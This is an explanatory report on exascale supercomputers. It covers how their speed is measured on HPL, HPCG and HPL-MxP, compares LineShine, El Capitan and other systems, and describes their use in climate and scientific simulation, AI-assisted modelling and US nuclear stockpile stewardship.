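# Exascale Computing in AI Development and National Security Competition

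## What is an exascale computer, and how is its speed measured?

An exascale computer is a supercomputer that sustains at least a billion billion (10^18) precise calculations per second on a standard test. In November 2026, five machines on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, met that mark: three in the United States, one in Germany and one in China. Public laboratories and computing centres run all five, mainly to simulate things that are hard to test directly, such as the climate decades ahead or the detonation of an ageing nuclear warhead. Governments now also see the machines as assets in the competition over artificial intelligence (AI), since similar hardware can train AI models. The United States restricts the sale of such hardware to China.

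Arguments about these machines usually start from a speed figure, but one machine can have several. LineShine, the Chinese system that has led the ranking since June 2026, has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflop/s. It reached 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL, the test used for the ranking. On two other tests, HPL-MxP and HPCG, it reached 7.92 and 0.022 exaflop/s. All four figures are correct, and they differ because of the precision of the numbers used in the calculations, the kind of problem, and the time the machine spends moving data instead of calculating.

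### Operations, precision and peak speed

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine completes per second. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s. According to Lu Yutong, chief designer of the LineShine supercomputer, seven billion people each doing one simple sum per second would need nearly a decade to match one second of the machine's work (Ma, 2026, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*).

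A number stored in 64 bits (FP64, or double precision) can carry about 16 significant decimal digits, one in 32 bits (FP32) about seven, and one in 16 bits (FP16) about three. "Low precision" below means 16 bits or fewer. Physical simulation has traditionally used FP64 because rounding errors can build up over millions of small steps. According to the organisers of the HPL-MxP benchmark, most simulation models require 64-bit accuracy, while machine-learning methods get the results they need at 32 bits and below.

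Shorter numbers take up less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process more of them at once. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists the speeds of the machine's LX2 processor: 60.3 trillion operations per second in FP64, 120.6 trillion in FP32 and 241.2 trillion in FP16. The whole machine has a peak of about 2.7 exaflops in FP64 and about 11 in FP16, so a figure in exaflops means little unless its precision is given. A Chinese industry ministry official announced in October 2026 that the country had 2,592 exaflops of "intelligent computing capacity". Ma reports that total without giving its precision, so it cannot be compared with LineShine's 2.198 exaflops.

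Peak speed is calculated from a computer's specifications, without running a program. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores, the parts of a processor that carry out instructions. Each core runs at 1.55 billion cycles per second and can complete 128 FP64 operations per cycle, so the computer's peak speed is 2.736 exaflop/s. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list notes that its peaks are based on the advertised clock rate, which may differ from the rate at which the chips actually run. Sustained speed is the number of operations in a real calculation divided by the time it took. The exascale threshold refers to sustained speed in FP64 on HPL.

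### Many nodes, one problem

No single chip comes near an exaflop/s in FP64. A supercomputer uses a fast network to connect thousands of nodes, each roughly a powerful server with its own processors and memory. LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two processors each, according to *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulation run on the machine. In most exascale systems, most of the arithmetic is done by accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do many similar calculations at once, while an ordinary central processing unit (CPU) handles the control work. Each node of Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has one CPU and four accelerators. LineShine has no separate accelerators and relies on matrix-calculation units inside its CPUs.

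To run a climate model on such a machine, programmers divide the atmosphere into blocks and give each node some of them. Each node advances its blocks by one time step, then exchanges the values along their edges with the nodes that hold neighbouring blocks before starting the next step. This exchange adds time to every step but does no arithmetic.

LineShine's nodes can perform arithmetic much faster than they can move data. One node can perform 120.6 trillion FP64 operations per second. Its fastest memory delivers about 8 trillion bytes per second, and its network connection about 0.2 trillion. Each FP64 number occupies 8 bytes, so to stay fully busy, a node must perform about 120 operations on every number it fetches from its fastest memory and about 4,800 on every number it receives from another node. Some calculations reuse their data that heavily, but many do not and leave the arithmetic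 units idle most of the time.

Coordinating many nodes also reduces speed. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Intel and Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois got Argonne's Aurora machine past the exascale threshold. A single node performed 139 trillion operations per second on HPL, but when 9,234 nodes ran together, each contributed 78.8% of that. The nodes must repeatedly wait for one another, so a brief network fault that delays one process can stall a whole column of others, and the failure of one component can end a job that has been running for hours. The team tested for slow nodes and unstable links before each large run, and rewrote one communication step after such stalls appeared at full scale.

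In practice, a supercomputer's size also depends partly on how much power its site can supply and how much heat the site can remove. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts during its HPL run. At the 690 watts that Dongarra gives for each processor, the processors alone use about 31 megawatts, and the rest goes to other parts such as memory and network. The most energy-efficient system in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for June, a small French machine called KAIROS, performs 73.28 billion operations per second per watt. Even at that rate, an exaflop/s would need 13.6 megawatts, and efficiency tends to fall somewhat as systems of the same design get larger.

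### HPL: dense equations in double precision

High Performance Linpack, or HPL, measures how long a computer takes to solve a very large system of linear equations. The system is dense, meaning that every unknown can appear in every equation. With N equations in N unknowns, the standard method takes about (2/3)N³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the running time. The operator chooses N, usually large enough for the problem to fill most of the computer's memory.

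For LineShine, N was 37,647,359, so the table of coefficients had about 1.4 × 10^15 entries and took up about 11 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory. The solution required about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, which took the entire machine four and a half hours at 2.198 exaflop/s.

The method, LU factorisation, rewrites the table (the matrix) as the product of two triangular ones, which make the unknowns easy to find. It works through the matrix in strips, which on Aurora were 384 columns wide, so the run needed almost 75,000 rounds. In each round, some of the processors factorise the current strip and send the result to the others. The program swaps rows to keep rounding errors small, and then all the nodes update the rest of the matrix with one large matrix multiplication. If the remaining part has n rows and columns and the strip is b columns wide, the multiplication takes time proportional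 to n²b, while communication grows only in proportion to nb.

Arithmetic therefore takes most of the time while n is large, but communication takes a larger share as n shrinks. Goto and colleagues measured this on Aurora. Multiplication took up most of the early rounds, but towards the end row swapping took longer than multiplication and the speed dropped.

Multiplying large dense matrices reuses each number many times, so machines get unusually close to their peak speeds on HPL. LineShine reaches 80% of its peak and JUPITER, the German system, 82%. Frontier reaches 66%, El Capitan 64% and Aurora 51%. Part of Aurora's shortfall arises because its peak includes the arithmetic capacity of its CPUs, which the team reserved for coordination. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has a peak of 2.821 exaflop/s, which is higher than LineShine's, so a ranking by peak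 would put the American machine first.

### HPCG: sparse equations and the limits of memory

Many physical simulations involve quite different calculations from HPL. When engineers model the flow of heat through a block of metal, they divide the block into small cells, and each cell exchanges heat only with its immediate neighbours. The resulting equations are sparse, meaning that nearly all the coefficients are zero, and a good program skips them. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, HPCG, solves a system of this kind by starting from a guess and improving it step by step. According to *EDAN* (2025), a study of memory delays, TOP500 adopted HPCG in 2014 as a complement to Linpack.

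In each step, the program fetches an 8-byte coefficient and a few bytes that record its position, then does one multiplication and one addition with the coefficient. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) puts the central calculation at about 0.2 operations per byte. A LineShine node needs about 15 operations per byte to run at full speed.

The fast memory of all 22,680 nodes can deliver about 181 petabytes per second. At 0.2 operations per byte, that limits the machine to roughly 36 petaflop/s, however fast its processors are. LineShine achieved 22.0 petaflop/s (0.022 exaflop/s), which is less than 1% of its peak arithmetic speed but about 60% of this estimated memory limit. Irregular memory access and communication between nodes probably explain much of the remaining 40%, since *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (2026) lists both, along with data movement, as the main limits on HPCG.

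Older machines with high memory bandwidth can do very well on HPCG. Japan's Fugaku has less than a quarter of El Capitan's HPL speed but reaches 16.0 petaflop/s on HPCG, close to El Capitan's 17.4. Aurora ranks fourth on HPL but sixth on HPCG, behind a commercial machine belonging to the Italian energy company Eni that has little more than half of Aurora's HPL speed.

### HPL-MxP: mostly low precision

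HPL-MxP (the letters stand for mixed precision) measures how much faster a machine can run when it may do most of the work with lower-precision numbers. As in HPL, the machine solves a dense system of equations, and the answer must be accurate to 64-bit standards. HPL-MxP's *Rules* prescribe two stages. The machine first factorises the matrix in low precision to get an approximate solution quickly. It then computes in FP64 how far that solution is from satisfying the equations, uses the low-precision factors to correct it, and repeats. A run is invalid if the corrections take more than 50 rounds or leave too large an error.

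The score is the number of operations that the solution would have required in double precision (FP64), about (2/3)N³, divided by the total time. LineShine's result of 7.92 exaflop/s means that it solved the problem as fast as a computer performing 7.92 billion billion FP64 operations per second would have, not that it performed that many itself. On large problems the low-precision stage takes nearly all of the time, so the test mostly measures the speed of 16-bit matrix multiplication. Using 8 bits instead of 16 can roughly double the score for the same answer. After 8-bit entries began to appear in late 2025, the organisers set 16 bits as the minimum.

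The test is also easier than HPL because its rules call for a matrix in which each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row, so the program can skip the row swaps and the communication they require. Simulations with sparse equations gain far less from shorter number formats. Kashi, Koukpaizan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision*, ran a sparse counterpart of the benchmark on an exascale machine and made it 1.6 times faster by mixing FP64 and FP32. When memory limits a program's speed, halving the size of each number can at best roughly double that speed.

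El Capitan leads HPL-MxP with 16.7 exaflop/s, about nine times its HPL score and more than twice LineShine's result. LineShine's HPL-MxP score is only 3.6 times its HPL score, which TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes to a CPU-only design without dedicated low-precision accelerators. By contrast, CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 accelerators, scores 0.135 exaflop/s on HPL and 24 times as much, 3.3 exaflop/s, on HPL-MxP. Chips like the B200 devote most of their circuitry to the low-precision multiplication that AI training depends on. HPL-MxP is the closest of the three benchmarks to AI training, although it does not train a model.

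### The five listed systems

TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the ten leading systems between its June and November lists, so June's HPL scores are still current. The table gives all speeds in exaflop/s. The HPCG and HPL-MxP scores come from the June lists, and the power figures are those TOP500 lists alongside HPL.

| System | Country | Peak (FP64) | HPL | HPCG | HPL-MxP | Power (MW) | Processors |
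|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.736 | 2.198 | 0.0220 | 7.92 | 42.2 | Chinese LX2 CPUs only |
| El Capitan | United States | 2.821 | 1.809 | 0.0174 | 16.7 | 29.7 | AMD chips that combine CPU and GPU |
| Frontier | United States | 2.056 | 1.353 | 0.0141 | 11.4 | 24.6 | AMD CPUs with AMD GPUs |
| Aurora | United States | 1.980 | 1.012 | 0.0056 | 11.6 | 38.7 | Intel CPUs with Intel GPUs |
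| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.226 | 1.000 | none submitted | 7.92 | 15.8 | Nvidia units that pair a CPU with a GPU |

LineShine leads in FP64 work, scoring about 21% higher than El Capitan on HPL and 26% higher on HPCG, two tests that stress opposite parts of a machine. On HPL-MxP it ranks fourth, practically level with JUPITER, which has less than half of LineShine's HPL speed and draws well under half as much power. The TOP500 ranks machines by FP64 performance, which limits its use as evidence about AI, because the same five machines rank in a different order when the arithmetic resembles that of AI training.

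### Machines that are not on the list

The TOP500 began in 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Germany, and it still depends on owners volunteering their results. Some submit only part of them, so JUPITER, for example, has no HPCG score. A full HPL run also occupies the whole machine for hours. Goto and colleagues write that Argonne stopped making full-system submissions for Aurora after November 2024 because it gave the machine's time to scientific projects.

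Other owners do not submit results to TOP500. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a paper on AI models for chemistry, describes work on two Chinese exascale machines. One was LineShine, which appeared in the ranking about two months later. The other, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each and is absent from the top ten. In November, TOP500 noted that it had received no submissions for large Chinese systems other than LineShine. Without an HPL result, outsiders cannot tell whether the second machine would pass the FP64 threshold or whether "exascale" refers to a lower precision. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones on the November list, a ratio that reflects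 willingness to submit as well as capacity.

The largest gap in the list is in company-owned systems. A few are included, such as Eagle, a part of Microsoft's Azure cloud with Nvidia H100 accelerators, which ranks seventh at 0.561 exaflop/s. Most AI data centres, where companies train and run their models, never submit a score, and their owners have little reason to spend hours of expensive accelerator time on an FP64 test. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest on record. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres, which are absorbing the new hardware while traditional supercomputers get lower priority.

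## What can exascale machines simulate that smaller ones cannot?

Smaller computers can run nearly all the simulations that exascale machines run, but only in less detail, over shorter periods or for smaller parts of the system. In climate science, the finer detail possible on exascale machines lets a global model represent individual thunderstorms. For some other problems, improving the method helps more than using a faster machine.

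### Cells, time steps and the cost of detail

A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into cells and stores a few numbers for each one, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The program applies the equations of fluid flow to the differences between neighbouring cells to calculate how much air, heat and water will cross each boundary in the next few seconds. It updates every cell, the nodes exchange their edge values, and the next time step begins. The same scheme works with other equations for ocean currents, earthquakes and exploding warheads.

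A climate model cannot directly simulate anything smaller than one of its grid cells. A thunderstorm is a few kilometres across, so a model with 100 km cells cannot simulate one. Its programmers instead add a formula, called a parameterisation, that estimates the average effect of storms on each cell. E3SM (2023), a climate modelling project of the US Department of Energy, identifies this treatment of storms as one of the key sources of uncertainty in traditional models. A model with cells a few kilometres wide can simulate large storms directly from its equations.

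Halving the width of the cells in all three directions turns each cell into eight. The time step must also be halved, because the calculation becomes unstable if a wind or wave can cross more than about one cell in a step. Twice as many steps on eight times as many cells make 16 times the work. In general, the work grows with the fourth power of the detail, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can use cells only 5.6 times narrower.

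Global climate models usually keep the number of vertical layers fixed, so halving the cell width takes about eight times the work. ICON, a model developed mainly in Germany and Switzerland, uses 90 atmospheric layers with both 10 km and 1.25 km cells, according to *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025). The finer grid has about 64 times as many columns of cells, and the time step falls from 75 seconds to 10, which makes about 480 times the work. If each halving takes eight times the work, going from 100 km to 1 km takes about a million times the work.

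### Global models with kilometre-sized cells

Climate scientists measure a model's speed in simulated days per day of computing. Klocke and colleagues estimate that 30 is enough to study the daily cycle of weather, that simulations of several decades start to become practical at 300, and that studies of centuries need about 3,000. Kilometre-scale global models used to run below 30. *Establishing a non-hydrostatic global atmospheric modeling system (iAMAS) at 3-km horizontal resolution* (2021) gives the range of earlier efforts as 0.10 to 0.65 simulated days per hour, or roughly 2 to 16 per day.

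In early 2023, E3SM's developers had ten days to test their new atmosphere model, SCREAM, on Frontier. With 3.25 km cells and 128 layers, it simulated 384 days per day of running time on 8,192 nodes, nearly double its best speed on Frontier's predecessor, Summit. Adding land and sea ice slowed it by 29%. A later run reached 458 days and won the first Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards the Gordon Bell prizes each year for outstanding uses of supercomputers.

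Three more recent models have smaller cells. ICON ran on Germany's JUPITER in 2025 with the ocean, vegetation and carbon cycle included. *SD3* (2026) describes a Chinese weather model that ran on 24,576 accelerators of the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, the second of the two Chinese exascale machines described above. 赵 (2026) identifies that machine as the Sugon 8000 in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*. LineShine's model has the smallest cells, at 1 km. Dongarra gives its speed as 1.73 simulated years per day for the atmosphere, 3.08 for the ocean and about 1 for the two coupled with land and ice.

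The table's last column shows each model's estimated speed on the same hardware with 1.25 km cells, based on the rule that computation grows with the cube of horizontal resolution.

| Model | Machine | Cell width | Parts simulated | Simulated days per day | Estimate at 1.25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM (2023) | Frontier | 3.25 km | atmosphere, land | 458 | 26 |
| ICON (2025) | JUPITER | 1.25 km | atmosphere, land, ocean, carbon cycle | 146 | 146 |
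| SD3 (2026) | Sugon 8000 | 1.5 km | atmosphere | 206 | 119 |
| LineShine model (2026) | LineShine | 1 km | atmosphere | 632 | about 1,230 |
| LineShine model (2026) | LineShine | 1 km | atmosphere, ocean, land, ice | about 365 | about 710 |

*SD3* presents its result as surpassing ICON's, but ICON is ahead when both models have cells of the same size. ICON on JUPITER also comes out more than five times as fast as SCREAM on Frontier, although JUPITER is slower on HPL. This estimate is somewhat unfair to SCREAM, which has more layers and would use Frontier's accelerators more efficiently on a finer grid. Still, much of the gain since 2023 must come from software and from chips better suited to the task, since the machines' headline speeds hardly differ.

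LineShine's lead also has more than one cause. Its model uses trained neural networks to replace two computationally demanding parts, the parameterisations of atmospheric physics and of certain wind-driven ocean waves. Dongarra credits these AI components with reducing the computing required by 62%. If running time fell in proportion, they made the model about 2.6 times faster, and without them it would have simulated about 0.66 years of the atmosphere per day. The model also handles some numbers at lower precision, but Dongarra gives no separate figure for that gain.

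For the same cell size, LineShine's coupled model runs about five times as fast as ICON. Memory bandwidth limits most climate models, and LineShine has about twice as much of it as JUPITER. Multiplying that by the 2.6-fold speedup from the AI components also gives about five. The close match is partly coincidence, because ICON also simulates carbon and marine life and the cube rule is approximate, but the AI components probably contributed at least as much to the speedup as the hardware.

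Benchmark runs are often short. The ICON benchmark covered three simulated hours, which take about 74 seconds at the model's top speed. The team planned a production run of 13 months. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has produced global projections covering several decades at about 0.6 simulated years per day. It chose 5 km cells for its next set, which covers 1990 to 2050.

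### Turbulence, materials and the brain

When air flows over a wing, eddies form in a wide range of sizes, with the smallest close to the surface. A direct simulation resolves all of them instead of approximating their effects. The friction Reynolds number (Reτ) is roughly the ratio of the largest eddies' size to the smallest's, and doubling it can take up to 16 times as much computation.

*Full Turbulence Simulation of Channel Flow at Reτ ≈ 1000* (2026) describes a run with 3.3 billion grid points. LineShine has completed a run at an Reτ of about 21,000, over 1.5 million time steps, and in June 2026 another at 43,000 was under way. If the work grows with the fourth power of Reτ, simulating a flow at 21,000 could take almost 200,000 times as much computation as one at 1,000, although programmers can reduce this considerably by using larger cells away from the wall. The LineShine program stores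 its data in FP32 and uses FP64 for the critical steps.

Researchers want these runs to settle an old dispute over how velocity fluctuations near a wall change as Reτ rises. The paper on the smaller flow compares several grids and concludes that only fully resolved data can answer this question reliably. Dongarra does not give the grid spacing of the LineShine run, so its size alone does not show that it can settle the dispute.

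Other simulations need an exascale machine mainly for its memory. One on LineShine follows 1.34 trillion atoms in a block of iron-germanium about three micrometres long. It shows how tiny magnetic whirls form, which might one day be used to store data. Another simulation represents 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in a human brain. It runs at 24 petaflop/s, about 1% of the peak of the 18,432 nodes it occupies. But those nodes have only about 100 bytes of memory per synapse, so a much smaller machine could not hold the network. Nobody has mapped every connection in a human brain, so the simulated wiring is partly assumed.

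### The 2026 Gordon Bell Prize

In November 2026, the ACM gave its main Gordon Bell Prize to ten researchers from Chinese institutions for simulating the electrons of the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms where an enzyme turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Swayne (2026) reports in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* that the code sustained 1.456 exaflop/s in double precision on 20,480 LineShine nodes, 58.9% of their peak, and 5.626 exaflop/s in mixed precision.

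A problem like this is hard because electrons influence one another, so a program has to consider their joint arrangements rather than refine a grid of cells. In a widely used model of the cofactor, 113 electrons share 76 orbitals, which allows about 10^35 arrangements, too many for any computer to list. 第一财经's *问鼎戈登·贝尔奖 曙光8000实现超算应用新突破* (2026) reports that the winning team used a neural network to represent the electrons' quantum state. In this method, the network assigns a weight to any given arrangement. The program samples arrangements, computes the energy they imply, and adjusts the network to lower it.

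The cofactor is also a standard example of a problem that might need a quantum computer, and the winning paper's title refers to closing that gap. Researchers using ordinary computers had already come close. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (January 2026) gives the cofactor's lowest energy to within the estimated accuracy that chemists need, although the result depends on extrapolation. It also suggests that simpler methods may be enough for realistic models of the cofactor.

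Some earlier calculations simulated the cofactor on much smaller machines. *exa-dmrg* (2026) mentions one on eight accelerators and describes its own on 256, which sustained 3.9 petaflop/s, less than 0.3% of the speed of the LineShine run. These programs compress the quantum state in different ways and to different accuracies, so their speeds do not show which answer is best. The prize-winning team went further, 赵 reports, by extending the calculation from the cofactor's resting state to intermediate stages of the reaction.

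### Combining simulation with AI

A neural network trained on a simulation's output can produce similar output much faster. Researchers call such a network an emulator if it replaces a whole model or a major part of one. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a review by a climate scientist, finds that emulators do well at weather forecasting and beat the physical models on some short-range measures. Scientists can tell how far to trust an emulator by running the original simulation and comparing the results.

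Emulators are much less reliable outside the conditions they were trained on. When researchers tested several by raising ocean temperatures everywhere, the results varied widely and were mostly unreliable. Gavin explains that emulators learn correlations, not physics. For example, because tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, an emulator tends to keep the atmosphere as it was, whereas a physical model would warm it. Current emulators also have no built-in response to carbon dioxide, so they cannot replace physical models in studies of climate change. One proposed remedy is to train them on simulations with sudden, almost random changes in ocean temperature. This would take many new runs of the physical models.

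LineShine's model replaces only some parts of a physical model with AI and keeps the rest. Gavin still considers such hybrids mostly experimental, because the AI components sometimes fail or give nonsensical results more often than the formulas they replace. LineShine's 62% saving is good evidence of speed, but only long runs can show whether the model stays accurate over decades.

AI also reduces the computation needed to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, the starting point for every forecast. Observations are incomplete, so forecasters run many slightly different simulations (an ensemble) and adjust them to fit the measurements. Each member requires a full simulation, which limits the size of the ensemble. *Global Attention with Linear Complexity for Exascale Generative Data Assimilation* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes STORM, an Oak Ridge-led system that generates plausible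 states directly with a neural network. On LineShine, a 1 km AI model completed this step for 10,240 ensemble members and made a 30-day forecast in a total of two hours. It ran on 20,000 nodes with a scaling efficiency of 65.8%.

In drug discovery, a team used 20,480 LineShine nodes to screen 10 trillion possible compounds in 22.6 hours. The AI generates only molecules that chemists could make through established reactions, and it learns which groups of compounds look promising. Physical simulations periodically check and correct it. The screening rate works out to about 6,000 compounds per second on each node, far too many to simulate individually, so the AI must have ruled out nearly all of them without simulation. The screen produces a list of candidates for laboratory testing, and the list's value depends on how well the AI's predictions agree with the simulations.

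### Where a larger machine stops helping

A simulation can divide its cells among many chips, but it must compute its time steps one after another. To simulate 3,000 days of climate in one day with ICON's 10-second steps, a machine would have to finish each step in 3.3 milliseconds, including all communication. JUPITER takes about 69 milliseconds, so simulating a century of climate would occupy most of the machine for about 250 days.

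Adding more chips brings smaller and smaller gains in speed. ICON's 1.25 km model needs at least 2,048 of JUPITER's chips to fit in memory, and with ten times as many it ran only 4.5 times as fast. Each chip then had about 16,000 columns of cells, and Klocke and colleagues found that about 11,000 are too few to use a chip fully. Dividing the grid into smaller blocks also gives each block a longer edge relative to its area. By a rule of thumb in the iAMAS paper, the columns that a chip must receive from its neighbours rise from less than 2% of its own to more than 5%. Part of the ocean calculation is even harder to divide, because it needs information from the whole globe at every step.

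These figures describe strong scaling, in which more chips work on the same problem. In weak scaling, the problem grows with the machine, and efficiency is usually much higher, so exascale machines are much better at running larger problems than at finishing existing ones sooner. ICON keeps about 90% efficiency when the problem and the machine both grow 64-fold, and the drug screening on LineShine has an efficiency of 80.9% in weak scaling and 65.8% in strong scaling. Dongarra's average of 84.4% across LineShine's applications is hard to interpret without knowing whether each application's figure is for strong or weak scaling.

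Many climate studies gain little from an exascale machine. They cover centuries with coarse cells, and *To exascale and beyond* (2024) notes that even conventional "high-resolution" runs contain too little parallel work to use accelerators fully. The ICON model needs 40 km cells to simulate about 3,200 days per day of computing, and at that resolution it can fill only two or three of JUPITER's nearly 6,000 nodes. A better use of the whole machine is to run several finer simulations at once. Klocke and colleagues calculate that JUPITER could complete six 30-year runs at 1.25 km, three for each of two warming scenarios, in about half a year.

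A finer grid also cannot correct errors in the physics. Cloud droplets are far smaller than any cell, so even a model with 1 km cells relies on formulas for how they form and merge. Scientists can find errors in the physics only by comparing many forecasts with the actual weather. SD3's developers have run it twice a day since 2021, with cells averaging 6 km. 赵 (2026) reports in *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围* that, in tests over 730 forecast periods, SD3's predictions of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for ten days, longer than those of the leading European and American models. The model needs only 12 nodes and 85 minutes for a ten-day global forecast with 12 km cells.

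Better software can matter more than a new machine. Most climate models are old programs written for CPUs, and many groups could not spare the years of work needed to move them to accelerators. Gavin describes how AI agents recently translated a complete ocean model to run on GPUs, quickly and without compromising its physics.

Better mathematics can achieve even more. The 2025 Gordon Bell Prize went to an American team for a tsunami warning system that uses sensor data to work out how the sea floor has moved and forecast the resulting waves. Scripps Oceanography's *2025 ACM Gordon Bell Prize Awarded for Breakthrough Research* reports that the work cut 50 years of supercomputer time to less than a second, a factor of more than a billion. insideHPC's *LLNL, UT Austin and UCSD Collaboration on Tsunami Forecasting* (2025) also credits El Capitan, then the world's fastest computer. The team used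 it to do the time-consuming calculations in advance, so that only a quick final step remains when an earthquake strikes.

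## What do weapons designers and intelligence agencies use them for?

Weapons designers use exascale machines to predict how nuclear warheads would perform, because the United States no longer conducts nuclear test explosions. El Capitan is the first exascale system dedicated to national security, according to *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies disclose far less about their computers, but a simple calculation shows that even an exascale machine could not break a modern cipher by trying every key.

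### From explosive tests to simulation

Nuclear weapons designers have used computers from early on. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* recounts how scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) in New Mexico used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to study whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, so designers could calculate what a device would do, explode it, and correct the calculation. Since 1992, they have had no new nuclear tests to check their calculations against.

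The Stockpile Stewardship Program, which began in 1995, maintains nuclear weapons through inspection, laboratory experiments and simulation. NNSA (2024) traces its supercomputing programme to the same period. *DOE ASCI Program*, an early description of the supercomputing programme, says the aim was to "shift promptly from nuclear test-based methods to computation-based methods". President Trump has posted on social media about resuming nuclear tests, but the fiscal 2027 budget request contains no line for them, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026).

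Like a climate model, a weapons simulation uses cells and time steps, but it has to combine the physics of chemical explosives, metals under extreme pressure, radiation and nuclear reactions. If the device is symmetrical about an axis, a two-dimensional slice is enough. A crack, a manufacturing flaw or a blow from one side breaks the symmetry, and the calculation needs three dimensions. With 1,000 cells in each direction, that raises the number of cells from a million to a billion.

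The National Academies' *Role and Importance of Exascale and Post-Exascale Computing for Stockpile Stewardship* (2023) explains that no existing computer can simulate a nuclear explosion at every relevant scale of length and time. Weapons codes therefore approximate the smallest and fastest processes, and scientists compare the predictions of different approximations with experiments.

### Ageing, yearly assessment and new warheads

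Plutonium damages its own crystal structure as it decays, and the explosives and plastics in a warhead also change with time. Inspectors take weapons apart to measure these changes, and designers use simulations to estimate whether the changes affect performance. *Plutonium Aging* (2026), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, finds that the plutonium in the stockpile appears to be ageing slowly. JASON expects further research to reduce the remaining uncertainty and deliver updated performance assessments by fiscal 2030.

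Each year the directors of the weapons laboratories report whether the warheads remain safe and reliable, and whether any problem requires a nuclear test. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) completed its 30th such assessment in fiscal 2025, covering one type of bomb and two types of warhead. According to LLNL (2026), the work drew on laboratory experiments, a better understanding of ageing and detailed 3D simulations. LLNL and Los Alamos National Laboratory also formally reviewed each other's weapons.

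Simulation plays a larger part in designing replacement warheads. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists seven simultaneous warhead modernisation programmes. Some stay close to older weapons. The W80-4, for a new air-launched missile, reuses existing designs and updates some components. The W87-1, for a new land-based missile, will be the first modern US warhead made entirely of newly manufactured parts, with new materials and production methods. LLNL intends to certify it without a nuclear test and plans the first unit for fiscal 2033.

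Engineers also simulate what happens to a warhead during storage, transport and flight. Sandia National Laboratories, the third US weapons laboratory, cut the time needed to build and test a model of the planned W93 warhead from six months to six weeks. With AI tools and a different way of dividing the model into cells, its simulations ran 35 times faster on a GPU machine called Cascade, without using El Capitan.

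### Checking the codes against experiments

Records of past nuclear tests provide the only full-scale check on a weapons code. Scientists simulate an old test and compare the result with the original measurements. Good agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers have also used many of these tests to adjust their codes. A code can reproduce the tests it was tuned to and still be wrong about a warhead with different materials.

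New experiments independently check parts of the problem. In hydrodynamic tests, engineers detonate high explosives around weapon components in which no nuclear explosion can occur. LLNL ran two major tests of this kind for the W87-1 in spring 2025. Subcritical experiments use real plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratories are building Scorpius, a 125-metre accelerator in a tunnel 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert, to examine plutonium during these experiments. JASON notes delays in the wider construction project.

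The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Livermore, compresses tiny capsules of hydrogen until the hydrogen fuses. Los Alamos researchers have simulated both the implosion and the neutron image that NIF's instruments should record, so they can compare the predicted image directly with the real one. The comparison checks the physics of fusion under extreme conditions, but on a very small scale. NIF's record shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules, about as much energy as two kilograms of TNT. A one-kiloton explosion releases roughly half a million times as much, so designers still depend on old nuclear tests to show that the separate parts of a code work together.

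### What El Capitan changed

The NNSA bought El Capitan to make detailed 3D simulations routine and to measure the uncertainty in their results. Designers know many of a simulation's inputs, such as the strength of an aged metal, only within a range, so they run an ensemble of simulations with different inputs and record how much the results vary. They compare this uncertainty with the margin, the gap between the weapon's predicted performance and the minimum at which it still works. Designers are confident when the margin is several times the uncertainty, and do more work when the two are about equal.

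Large ensembles need a lot of computing time because halving the statistical error from random sampling takes four times as many runs. According to LLNL, El Capitan can complete 3,000 standard-resolution 3D problems in a day, or 170 high-resolution ones. Each high-resolution problem thus takes about 18 times as much work. Halving the cell width would take 16 times as much, so the high-resolution runs probably use cells about half as wide.

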